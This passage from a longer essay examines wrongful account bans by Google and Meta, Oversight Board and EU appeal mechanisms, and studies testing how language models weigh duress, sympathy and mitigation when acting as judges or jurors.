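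Google defended both decisions after the police had cleared the men. Its head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. They had also found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the video, but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning after the family had slept without pyjamas. A support agent told Cassio that sending the pictures had broken the chat service's rules.

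Google told Gizmodo, in *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*, that its staff review every appeal and reinstate accounts closed in error. It evidently did not consider it an error to close the accounts of two fathers over photos of their sick children. The reporter later told the blog Pixel Envy, in *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, that neither father ever got his account back, though one recovered some data that Google had given to the police.

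### The fact outside the image

Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, agreed with the police that medical images are not abuse material, because the person taking them has no sexual purpose. If Mark's account was true, he had done nothing that needed excusing. But an abuser could have taken the same picture, so a reviewer who saw only the photograph could not have known Mark's purpose.

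Google had tried to deal with this by consulting paediatricians, so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions. That helps only when the reviewer can see the condition. Parents photograph a child because they do not know what is wrong, and sometimes the doctor finds nothing. The absence of a rash is weak evidence that a father had another motive, especially when he had reported swelling.

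Human reviewers failed to clear Mark even though they had the authority to do so. By his second appeal, they also had access to his explanation and the conclusion of a police officer who had searched the same account. Google's refusal then depended on which evidence it decided should count, so better image recognition would not have changed it.

Google could reply that its rules may be stricter than criminal law. Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several technology companies, told The New York Times (republished in the NZ Herald) that paedophiles also collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. That is a good reason to remove such a picture from a public site, but a much weaker reason to close the account of a father who sent it only to his wife.

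In *Understanding the intentions of Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM) sharers*, Facebook researchers Buckley, Andrus and Williams (2021) tried to judge users' intent from the rest of their accounts, looking for signs such as a hidden identity, searches that sexualise children and links to groups that do so. They examined 150 accounts that Facebook had reported for uploading abuse material and estimated that more than 75 per cent of the users had not meant to harm a child. Non-malicious users included people who shared an image in outrage or as a bad joke, and teenagers exchanging pictures with a partner. Facebook still removed and reported everything, because sharing an image can harm the child whatever the motive, but the researchers wanted the response to the user to depend on intent. Their estimate rests on investigators' judgment, and they warned against treating it as a precise measure.

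In October 2022, two months after the fathers' story appeared, Jasper announced that Google would let people support an appeal with documents from the police or independent professionals. Much still depended on the reviewer, as a case the next year showed. Jennifer Watkins, an Australian medical worker, lost her account because her seven-year-old son had filmed his bottom on a dare and uploaded the video to YouTube. She explained this in her appeal, but Google rejected it, and support agents told her that the video broke the rules even if the child had not understood what he was doing. More than a month later, a day after a reporter asked about the case, Google restored the account and accepted her explanation that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

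According to Google's current help page, penalties range from an educational warning to account closure, and users can appeal twice, the second time with further information. A warning and the removal of the video would have been enough in the Watkins family's case.

### Would an abuser give the same explanation?

Some abusers would surely claim a medical reason for their pictures. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a report that led to the arrest of a medical professional who had abused patients, and such a person could easily describe his pictures as clinical. A parent who abuses a child could claim to have been worried about a rash. If Google restored every account whose owner mentioned a doctor, the explanation would soon become useless for telling innocent users from abusers.

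Suppose Google closes 1,000 accounts over new images, and 980 of the owners are abusers while 20 are parents with medical photographs. All 20 parents and half of the abusers say that a doctor asked for the pictures. Only 20 of those 510 claims, or 4 per cent, are true. Google then asks for confirmation from the clinic, and 18 parents and 5 abusers supply it. Of the 23 confirmed claims, 18 are true, or 78 per cent. Five abusers would still be a serious number, so a reviewer should also check that the images fit the doctor's request and that the account holds no others.

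Accepting a false explanation would not stop a police investigation, because Google has to report the images whatever it does with the account. Google could also scan a restored account more closely, a safeguard its help page already mentions. An abuser who regained the account could use it to store and share pictures again, which justifies keeping it locked while someone checks the claim, but not ignoring a clinic's record or a police clearance.

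Nobody outside Google knows how many parents need such a check. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. If one in 1,000 of those closures was a mistake, about 270 people would have been affected that year, few enough for staff to telephone their doctors. Jasper called the false positive rate extremely low but gave no figure. The national centre counted more than 4,260 potential new child victims that year, including Mark's and Cassio's sons.

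### Accounts run from scam compounds

When traffickers force a worker to commit fraud, closing the worker's account is a separate matter from judging the worker. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia advertise well-paid jobs abroad, take the recruits' passports and make them run online scams from guarded compounds. The Oversight Board's *Taiwan Job Scam Warning*, a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, cites estimates of about 100,000 trafficked workers in Cambodia and 120,000 in Myanmar. Meta reported disrupting nearly 12 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025.

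Minh, a hypothetical recruit, answers an advertisement for customer service work. His employers lock him in a compound and threaten to beat him unless he poses as a wealthy investor called Claire. As Claire, he persuades a retired nurse to put her savings into a fake fund. Minh acts under duress, but the nurse loses the same money as she would to a willing swindler. Meta should close Claire's profile without waiting to find out who is operating it.

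The Oversight Board cites an estimate that the syndicates steal about $64 billion a year. If they had 300,000 workers, each would bring in about $213,000 a year on average, so a week's delay in acting on one worker's accounts could cost strangers about $4,000. Minh has no right to keep a false profile, and the platform can close it without accusing him of anything. His captors might punish him for losing it, but leaving it open would shift the harm to people like the nurse. His personal account needs more care, because it may be his only way to ask for help.

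Reporting Minh by name as a fraudster would be a judgment about him, and it could still count against him after his escape. His messages prove the fraud but look the same as those of someone who took the job willingly. A careful report would describe what the account did and mention any sign that it was run from a compound that holds trafficked workers. Meta should also preserve the messages, since Minh may need them to show that he was acting on orders.

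### The non-punishment principle

Under the non-punishment principle, states should not punish trafficking victims for unlawful acts that they were compelled to commit. Article 26 of the Council of Europe's 2005 convention against trafficking requires states to make it possible not to penalise such victims, but lets each state decide how. Prosecutors may drop the case, a court may withhold punishment, or the law may provide a defence.

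Since 2015, section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act has provided a defence in England and Wales for victims of slavery or exploitation who commit crimes. An adult must have acted under compulsion that resulted from the slavery or exploitation. It must also be the case that a reasonable person in the same situation, of the same age and sex and with any illness or disability the defendant has, would have had no realistic alternative. Unlike ordinary duress, the defence does not require a threat of death or serious injury. Defendants who were under 18 at the time do not have to prove compulsion. The defence excludes many grave crimes, including murder, kidnapping and robbery, but it is available for fraud.

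The principle covers only what Minh's captors made him do, so it would not protect him if he stole from another captive for his own benefit. His case would also be harder if he had known from the start that the job was fraud and only later found he could not leave, or if he had become a supervisor who beat new recruits. The principle limits punishment by the state. It does not give anyone a right to keep a fraudulent account, and it does not settle whether the nurse can recover her money.

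A willing scammer caught in a police raid would probably claim coercion too. The police can look for confiscated passports, injuries, ransom demands and the original job advertisement. Meta's moderators can check little of this, but they do not need to, because Meta closes Claire's profile whether the claim is true or false. A lie about coercion therefore gains the scammer nothing from Meta, whereas a false medical explanation could get an abuser's account restored.

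Meta could also help people like Minh before they leave home. The Taiwan case began when Meta's classifier removed a police department's warning about fraudulent job offers because it listed phrases that scammers use. This time the exonerating facts were in the post, but a human reviewer missed the anti-fraud hotline and the fact that the police had posted it, and upheld the removal. Meta restored the post after the Oversight Board took the case. The Board recommended showing a notice to users who interact with suspicious job posts that Meta is not confident enough to remove. Such a notice might have stopped Minh from replying.

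### The Oversight Board's first decision on a ban

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent account closure. In 2025 Meta had closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third directed a sexual insult at her. Meta also submitted a post with an anti-gay slur against politicians and one that showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation. In its own *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta explained that it had referred the case because safety, free expression and dignity conflicted.

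The threats stayed up until the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, staff removed only the insult. After the second, they found the bullseye posts and closed the account. The account had not quite reached the number of strikes for automatic closure, so Meta relied on its rule for a single grave violation.

The Board upheld the ban. It considered the posts credible threats to shoot the journalist and an invitation to the account's followers to do the same. It found no sign that they were figurative and no public interest in keeping them. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, and the owner had not changed his behaviour. The Board therefore concluded that only permanent closure would protect the journalist.

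But the Board criticised the lack of any penalty between those restrictions and a ban. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which has little effect on people who never do so, and accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer cannot broadcast live anyway. The Board suggested a read-only period as a penalty for rule-breaking posts. For grave threats, it thought a long but time-limited suspension might be more proportionate where there were mitigating factors.

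It did not list those factors, and it had no statement from the account's owner, because Meta had brought the case. Coercion is an obvious candidate. Suppose the violent partner of Ruth, the invented benefit claimant, makes her post a threat against one of his former colleagues. A six-month suspension would stop further threats from that account, as a ban would, but she could return to it after leaving him. Before reopening the account, Meta would need to check that he no longer had control. If Meta could not confirm this, it would have good reason to extend the suspension to protect the colleague.

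The Board also wanted people to be able to give written reasons when they appeal. It recommended exploring labels they could attach to an appeal, such as "it's satire", and giving priority to human review in borderline cases. It pointed out that rerunning the same automated check on the same material is not an effective appeal.

Written reasons would help only if reviewers knew which ones to accept. Mark gave his reasons in writing and still lost. The labels the Board mentions describe what a post means, so they would not cover a doctor's request, a hacked account or a threat from a partner. Meta could add labels for these and tell reviewers what evidence to ask for, much as Deliveroo's staff already knew when to correct a rider's score after an accident.

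Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles rather than formal recommendations. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process transparency* (2026), Meta welcomed the decision, stressed that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised initial responses after a review. The statement did not commit Meta to suspensions or written appeals.

The Oversight Board may soon be more specific. On 2 December 2026 it announced a second case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had closed an Instagram account because its profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and its name contained a racial slur. The account had no other content and its owner did not appeal, so the Board will again have to consider context without the owner's explanation.

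### Errors and appeals in 2025 and 2026

The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its first ban case. Many came from people who said Meta had closed their accounts for child abuse material they had never posted, or after strangers had hijacked the accounts. Some reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The commenters had a reason to write, so their complaints cannot establish an error rate.

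In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Its spokesman said that the new tools made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than staff and caught 10 per cent more violations, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). The number of people who wrongly lose an account also depends on how many accounts Meta judges. If staff would have made 1,000 mistakes, the tools would make 870 on the same cases, but they would make 1,740 if cheaper review led Meta to judge twice as many accounts.

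Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents and wrote to its employees, but Meta restored the accounts only when The New York Times intervened. In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto learned within minutes of appealing that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken, so she could not have known what to explain.

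The Digital Services Act gives people in the European Union stronger rights to challenge a platform's decision, first internally and then before an independent body. Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally in the Act's first two years. That figure covers removed posts and reduced visibility as well as bans, and, like Michigan's appeal figures, it includes only decisions that someone challenged.

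Independent review has done much less for people who lose a whole account. More than 14,000 users asked Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, to review bans or restrictions, and over 5,000 of these disputes were eligible, according to Courthouse News. Where the centre could examine a removed post, it overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of disputes, but in most suspension cases it had no content to examine. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, says platforms were usually "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content. According to MyJoyOnline, Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account-ban cases, or about 2 per cent. Unlike Google's reviewers, who had Mark's photographs but gave too little weight to his explanation, the centre's reviewers can read a user's explanation but usually have no photograph or post to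 compare it with.

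## Language models as judges

Mark, the father who lost his Google account, explained his photographs in writing, and Google rejected his explanation. A large language model, which learns to predict what comes next in a text from vast amounts of writing, can read such an explanation in full. It could also read a letter from Ruth, the invented benefit claimant: "He stood behind me and told me the number. I knew what he would do if I typed the real one."

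Researchers have tested language models on a criminal appeal, real acquittals, sentencing and invented jury trials. The better models apply legal rules well and can recognise mitigation that a court has already accepted. Much less evidence shows that they give a plea its proper weight, and very little of that evidence concerns threats, emergencies or poverty.

### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

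In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges and later with 91 law students. The case was an appeal to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding atrocities committed by an army he had supplied. He argued that the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes themselves.

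Participants read the facts, both sides' arguments, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal ruling. In half the versions, the earlier ruling held that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. In the other half, it held that the prosecution had to prove specific direction, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

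Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 25 times on each of the four versions. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction. The figures for students and judges are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| Earlier ruling favoured | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
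| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

When the law favoured conviction, the judges were far more lenient toward the sympathetic general, while GPT-4o and the students treated both men almost alike. But only about eight judges saw each version, and, oddly, they upheld the sympathetic general's conviction more often when the earlier ruling favoured him than when it went against him. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sympathy influenced the judges than of how large its effect was.

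Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly. That seems generous, since the model upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favoured the defendant. They suspect it learned from its training text that appeal courts usually uphold lower courts' decisions.

The researchers then told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its answers often mentioned the general's work for reconciliation, but only to dismiss it. The researchers also gave it Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped cave explorers who kill and eat one of their party to survive. The story is a classic puzzle about necessity, and its five fictional judges disagree about the case. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would free the sympathetic general. When told to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the general's case itself,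 it upheld the conviction every time.

Most later models also decided more like the students than the judges. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and did not respond to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout responded to both. GPT-4.1 came closest to the judges, but it responded to sympathy at only one of the two randomness settings tested and tended to go against precedent at the other. Posner and Saran suggest that newer models responded to the sympathetic details because they could process every document in full, whereas GPT-4o received summaries of the longest ones. This explanation is doubtful because those details were in the statement of facts and the two sides' arguments, which GPT-4o also received in full.

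In a second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5, a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. They again made one side more sympathetic. GPT-5 made no legal errors, while the 61 federal judges who had already decided the same dispute reached the legally correct result significantly less often.

### Is it a fault to ignore sympathy?

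A general's regret after the war has no bearing on whether a statute requires specific direction, so a judge who ignores it applies the law correctly and also protects unpopular defendants. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so the unsympathetic general's lawyer would have had nothing to challenge.

Posner and Saran, by contrast, argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome, and that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decided like a student. The comparison with students is a weak argument, since students may be right to disregard a defendant's manners even if they lack experience.

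Their point about departing from rules is stronger, and the Dutch childcare cases illustrate it. For years the precedents supported the all-or-nothing rule, and a model that followed them would have approved the debt of €56,071. However, the Dutch judges approved it too, so having a human judge does not guarantee flexibility.

These experiments don't settle how a model would judge Ruth. The general's remorse came after his crimes, whereas the threat explains why Ruth typed a false figure, and it is legally relevant. A model that follows the law in ignoring remorse might also follow it in giving duress full weight. But that model would serve her badly if her case fell just outside the rule, for instance because an English court did not regard the beating she feared as serious injury.

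### A defence lawyer for the model

GPT-4o's tendency to uphold convictions resembles the "guilty bias" described in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026). Models that predict verdicts usually learn from written judgments, whose descriptions of the facts tend to follow the prosecution's account. They then treat the accusation in a new case as if it were already proven.

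Jeong and Lee's remedy is to give one model two roles, judge and defence lawyer, and take each case through the three stages of analysis common in civil-law countries such as South Korea and Germany:

- **Offence:** whether the defendant did what the law forbids, with the required state of mind.
- **Unlawfulness:** whether a justification, such as self-defence or necessity, made the act permissible.
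- **Culpability:** whether the court can hold the defendant personally responsible.

At each stage the model makes a finding as judge. Then, instructed to act as a defence lawyer, it looks for any reasonable doubt. It then reconsiders as judge and may accept only arguments that fit the facts. If the defendant wins at any stage, the model acquits and stops. The lawyer's instructions mention necessity at the second stage and duress at the third, where they also suggest arguing that a desperate person's conduct was inevitable. Ruth would probably lose at the first stage, because she knowingly gave a false figure, and would depend on the third for an acquittal.

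In one real case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife, shouted that he would kill the defendant and cut him on the abdomen and elbow. Someone took the knife away. The defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes and called the police twice, and the man died. The model at first rejected self-defence because the danger had ended once the man was disarmed and on the floor. In the role of lawyer, it pointed out that he was still struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant was waiting for the police. It then found justified self-defence, without having received any new facts.

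### Fewer wrongful convictions, more wrongful acquittals

Jeong and Lee tested the method on 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts (2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions). The table compares the method with the same models working through the same stages without a lawyer. Wrongful guilty findings and wrongful acquittals are model verdicts that contradict the court's.

| Model | Wrongful guilty findings, without and with lawyer | Wrongful acquittals, without and with lawyer |
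|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.49% → 16.69% | 9.99% → 31.29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.19% → 29.89% | 1.16% → 36.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.73% → 46.39% | 45.08% → 19.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.75% → 61.95% | Not given |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.71% → 58.46% | Not given |

The number of acquitted people whom Qwen found guilty fell from 1,792 to 354, while the number of convicted people whom it acquitted rose from 129 to 404. Jeong and Lee defend this trade-off by quoting the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

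The balance changes in a court where few defendants are innocent. Suppose 30 of 1,000 defendants deserve an acquittal. At Qwen's rates, the model would convict about 25 of them without a lawyer and 5 with one. But wrongful acquittals among the other 970 would rise from about 97 to 304. That is about ten extra wrongful acquittals for each innocent person spared, close to the ratio in the maxim. A legislature might accept that ratio for shoplifting but not for violent assault.

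Of the 404 wrongful acquittals, the model made 370 at the first stage, and in about two-thirds of those it answered "no" after concluding in its reasoning that the offence was proved. It accepted an unfounded justification in 21 cases and an unfounded excuse in 13. These small numbers are only mildly reassuring, because defendants acquitted at the first stage never reached the justification and excuse stages.

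Other models responded differently from Qwen, so its results may not generalise. The lawyer made Llama convict more innocent people and made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini, whose improvement amounted to about 26 of the 2,121 acquittals. GPT-4.1-mini's score for reasoning through the three stages rose, but only from 0.08 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect.

The verdict can also depend heavily on the wording of the lawyer's instructions, which the defendant might never see. When Jeong and Lee gave Qwen a milder lawyer, its wrongful guilty findings rose from 16.69 to 58.84 per cent.

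### How few of the acquittals involve constrained choice

In 1,464 of these 2,121 acquittals (69 per cent), the court found that the prosecution had not established the offence, often because the evidence was weak. Those acquittals had nothing to do with threats or emergencies. Another 431 (20 per cent) rested on a justification, and 226 (11 per cent) on a lack of culpability.

Jeong and Lee sorted the cases by keywords in the judgments, and a police investigator checked the results. Among the justifications, 118 cases came under self-defence and only 20 under "emergency evacuation", a literal translation of the Korean term for necessity. Duress has no listed keyword. The nearest category, "expectability", has 34 cases and concerns whether the defendant could have been expected to act lawfully in her situation. Together, necessity and expectability account for about 2.5 per cent of the acquittals.

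With Qwen, the lawyer helped about equally on all three grounds for acquittal. Wrongful guilty findings fell from 85.79 to 17.08 per cent where the offence was not established, from 86.31 to 17.40 per cent for justifications, and from 72.57 to 12.83 per cent for lack of culpability. This is encouraging, but the measure counts any acquittal as correct, even one for the wrong reason. A model that acquitted Ruth because it thought she had told no lie would be scored as correct even though it had not considered the threat. The paper also gives no separate results for necessity or expectability.

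Another 298 acquittals have some bearing on poverty because their keywords concern unpaid debts. In such cases a court may have to decide whether a borrower committed fraud or merely defaulted. A borrower who meant to repay and then lost his job deceived nobody, so his poverty supports a denial of fraud and he needs no excuse. A model that accepts the prosecution's account too readily could mistake default for fraud, much as Michigan's software treated needing money as a sign of fraud.

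Any of these methods can fail if the case description has too little detail. The editing rules in *PROSE* (2026), another project on guilty bias, list what a description must state to show necessity, including a specific danger at the time of the act, the interest that the act protected, the absence of an obviously less harmful alternative, and a direct link between the act and avoiding the danger. A parent who writes "I claimed the money because my son needed insulin" has covered the danger and the link but not the alternatives. A caseworker, or a model in conversation with her, could ask whether a hospital would have supplied the insulin, but the models in the experiments described here had to judge from a fixed text.

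### Recognising mitigation and weighing it

Defendants without a complete defence depend on mitigation. In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write the reasoning and verdict for real Chinese cases, 1,022 of them criminal. Among other things, they measured whether each model correctly identified that a defendant had a mitigating circumstance, such as surrender, confession, remorse or compensation paid to the victim. Six of the seven general-purpose models scored between 0.960 and 0.974 out of 1, with Gemini 3 Pro highest and GPT-5.4 at 0.963. The seventh, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.882.

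These scores are less impressive than they look. The models received the court's own findings of fact, so a judge had already decided whom to believe. The measure also records only whether a defendant has any mitigating circumstance. In the English sentencing example, the mothers S and T both pleaded guilty. If the plea counted as mitigation, a model could score full marks for both women without identifying T's hardship.

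Hu and colleagues' examples of mitigating circumstances all come after the crime. They do not include poverty or coercion, which may explain why someone committed the crime. One of the examples, compensation, is easier for a defendant with savings.

The benchmark tests how much weight a model gives to mitigation only indirectly, through the length of the sentence. If the court imposed ten months and the model eight, the model scores 0.8. The general-purpose models averaged between 0.602 and 0.786, so even the best was off by about a fifth on average. The score cannot show whether a model undervalued the mitigation or misjudged the seriousness of the crime.

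Models also differ in their baseline sentences. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models to sentence a doctor or a receptionist for stealing from patients. The receptionist's average sentence ranged from 2.08 years with DeepSeek V3.1 to 3.94 years with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. These averages are rough because each comes from about ten answers, but a gap of nearly two years could easily exceed any reduction for mitigation.

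### When an explanation makes things worse

Making a statement can also hurt a defendant. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) used GPT-5.4 to generate 500 contested American criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models then played jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and judged each case with and without a statement from the defendant. The statements expressed remorse, appealed for sympathy or tried to justify the defendant's actions. Wu includes duress and necessity among the possible defences. Verdicts ranged from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crime).

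The statement made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models. The changes were small, at most about 0.6 points in either direction, and most verdicts stayed the same.

| Model | Statement made verdict lighter | Statement made verdict harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% |

A harsher verdict can be justified when a defendant's statement includes an admission. A woman who says "he came at me and I grabbed the knife" offers a defence but also admits holding the knife. The invented cases have no correct verdicts, so the experiment cannot show how often a statement misled the models and how often it gave them a good reason to convict. Some of the reasons the models gave are troubling, however. One juror played by GPT-4o Mini acquitted a defendant without his statement but convicted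 him with it, partly on the grounds that his privileged position and manner made his regret less sympathetic.

In one case, a plea worked as a claim of duress should. A juror played by Gemini 3 Flash found a woman guilty of concealing a murder weapon, then acquitted her after she explained that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. This is a single example, and Wu does not report separate results for duress.

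Language models can be more likely to blame people who justify themselves, even when they admit nothing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers added self-justifying language, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. The share of verdicts that blamed the writer alone rose by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. With a self-justifying ending, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

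Someone who pleads duress can hardly avoid justifying herself. But Ruth's letter would also inform the model of a threat, whereas the sentence added in the Reddit study gave the model no new information about the dispute. The Reddit result is a reason for Ruth to describe what happened and leave out "I did nothing wrong", but it does not show that pleading duress would harm her.

The way someone told the story mattered much more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each dispute retold in the first or third person without the forum's usual language, 24.3 per cent of verdicts changed. Repeating the original question changed about 8 per cent. If a caseworker summarised Ruth's letter as "the claimant states that her partner was present", a model might reach a different verdict even if the summary left out nothing important.

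The form of the answer also mattered. In a smaller sample, the share of responses that blamed the writer fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent when the models could give free-form advice instead of choosing a verdict. A list of permitted verdicts can distort a model's judgment, much as Michigan's questionnaire limited what claimants could say.

Models are more lenient than people on some questions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models largely agreed with people about whether patients were responsible for their own harmful behaviour, but were much less likely to judge the patients at fault. A model with that tendency might spare Ruth, but it might equally spare a claimant whom nobody had threatened.

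Models may also miss some circumstances that people care about. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people judge breaking a law for a parent differently from breaking it for a stranger, while many models distinguish the two less or inconsistently. That could count against the parent who needed insulin for her child.

The same paper examined stories that contain an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. Changing the circumstances around the order greatly changed people's judgments but barely changed the models', probably because developers train models to follow instructions. These stories don't test duress, because an order is not a threat. But Minh, the invented recruit in the scam compound, acted on orders, and a model judging him would have to consider what his captors would do if he refused.

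### Newer models and a missing test

None of these experiments used the strongest models of December 2026. The most recent models, in Wu's study, included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen-2.5-7B, which produced the most striking improvement in Jeong and Lee's study, is a small model from 2024.

The newest models probably make fewer mistakes in reading and reasoning. GPT-5 applied the law without error, and Jeong and Lee found that commercial models contradicted themselves much less often than Qwen. The conviction rates for innocent defendants, 84 per cent without a lawyer and 17 per cent with one, may therefore not hold for current models.

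The findings about how much weight models give to a threat may last longer. How much a threat should reduce blame is partly a moral judgment, and a model's answer depends on its training and instructions as well as its ability. A more capable model could therefore state the rules on duress correctly and still give Ruth's fear too little weight. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, both recent models, responded to defendants' statements in opposite ways.

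Posner and Saran say that judges, arbitrators and lawyers have begun to use general-purpose models for legal analysis, and Wu reports that some lawyers rehearse their cases before simulated juries. Neither paper identifies a court or agency that uses a model to weigh duress, necessity or mitigation. Jeong and Lee propose their method only as support for legal professionals, and Hu and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark does not mean a model is ready for use in court.

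None of these studies measures how the verdict changes when the only difference is whether a defendant acted under threat, in an emergency or for lack of money. Models can use these concepts. In a discussion printed in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), several model agents discuss a parent forced to choose between two children and recommend empathy for decisions made under extreme duress. But the coercion in that story is obvious, whereas Ruth's letter never uses the word "duress".

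Researchers could easily build a direct test by writing several versions of Ruth's file that differ in one fact. In one, her partner threatens to beat her that night. In another, he threatens only to leave her, and in a third, nobody threatens her but she is two months behind with the rent. Researchers could ask each model for a verdict and a decision about the debt, and ask experienced judges to decide the same files. Some versions should include messages that disprove the threat, since a model that believes every plea would otherwise do well. Others should state the same facts in flat official language, to check whether the model responds to the threat or to the way Ruth describes it.

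## Who should weigh a claim of duress

Researchers have not yet tested how language models weigh a threat against a broken rule, but benefits offices, platforms and courts already have to decide who will hear claims of duress. Some lawyers want a person to decide these claims, while others trust fixed rules more because officials with discretion can favour people they like. A compromise would let software search for signs of hardship but have a person decide every penalty.

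### The case for a human decision

Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that an agency that automates a policy is choosing to govern by rules, because the software settles in advance what follows from each set of facts. She thought this sensible where consistency matters more than judgment, but argued that agencies should not automate a policy that lets people plead extenuating circumstances the software cannot anticipate. She treated a law providing that an official "may" do something as a sign that a person should decide.

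Automation can also remove an exception without a vote. Citron cites an account of IT specialists in Massachusetts who talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate. For the same reason, an agency could easily drop an exception for coerced claimants.

Part of her argument has weakened since 2008, because a language model can read a letter like the one from Ruth, the invented benefit claimant. The better argument now is about responsibility. Somebody has to decide whether a person of reasonable firmness would have typed the false figure, and if a caseworker decides, an appeal judge can ask her why. A model can also write out reasons, but nobody answers for them unless an official adopts them as her own.

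In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq looked for a general principle that would justify such a right and found none. He doubts that human decisions always treat people with more respect than machine decisions do. In a crowded welfare office, a claimant may get a few minutes with a stranger who ranks her quickly and perhaps dislikes her, and an impersonal machine could be less humiliating. A 2015 meta-analysis of screening for partner violence, by Hussain and colleagues, offers some support for this. The odds that someone disclosed abuse were about 37 per cent higher on a computer questionnaire than in a face-to-face interview.

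Huq also considers people who want a human to show them mercy. He replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that has sound training data, meets the industry's usual standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

Huq's reply about mercy does not apply to Ruth, because if she meets the conditions for duress she is entitled to an excuse, just as someone who told no lie is entitled to an acquittal. He also accepts that machines are unsuited, now and for the foreseeable future, to decisions with an ethical element, and whether Ruth should have resisted is plainly such a decision. His case against a general right to a human decision is strong for predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss a hearing, but it leaves room for a narrower right to have a person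 judge an excuse.

He draws a related distinction between predicting an event and finding out what happened. In his example, adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees that it is blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had changed. Suppose nine in ten people with a mismatch like Ruth's had lied freely. An official could use that figure to decide which files to open first, but a neighbour who heard the threats could tell him something about Ruth herself. Huq points out that a machine can receive individual evidence too, and that people often rely on generalisations. The distinction therefore supports collecting better evidence about Ruth, whether a person or a machine judges it.

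### The right to be an exception

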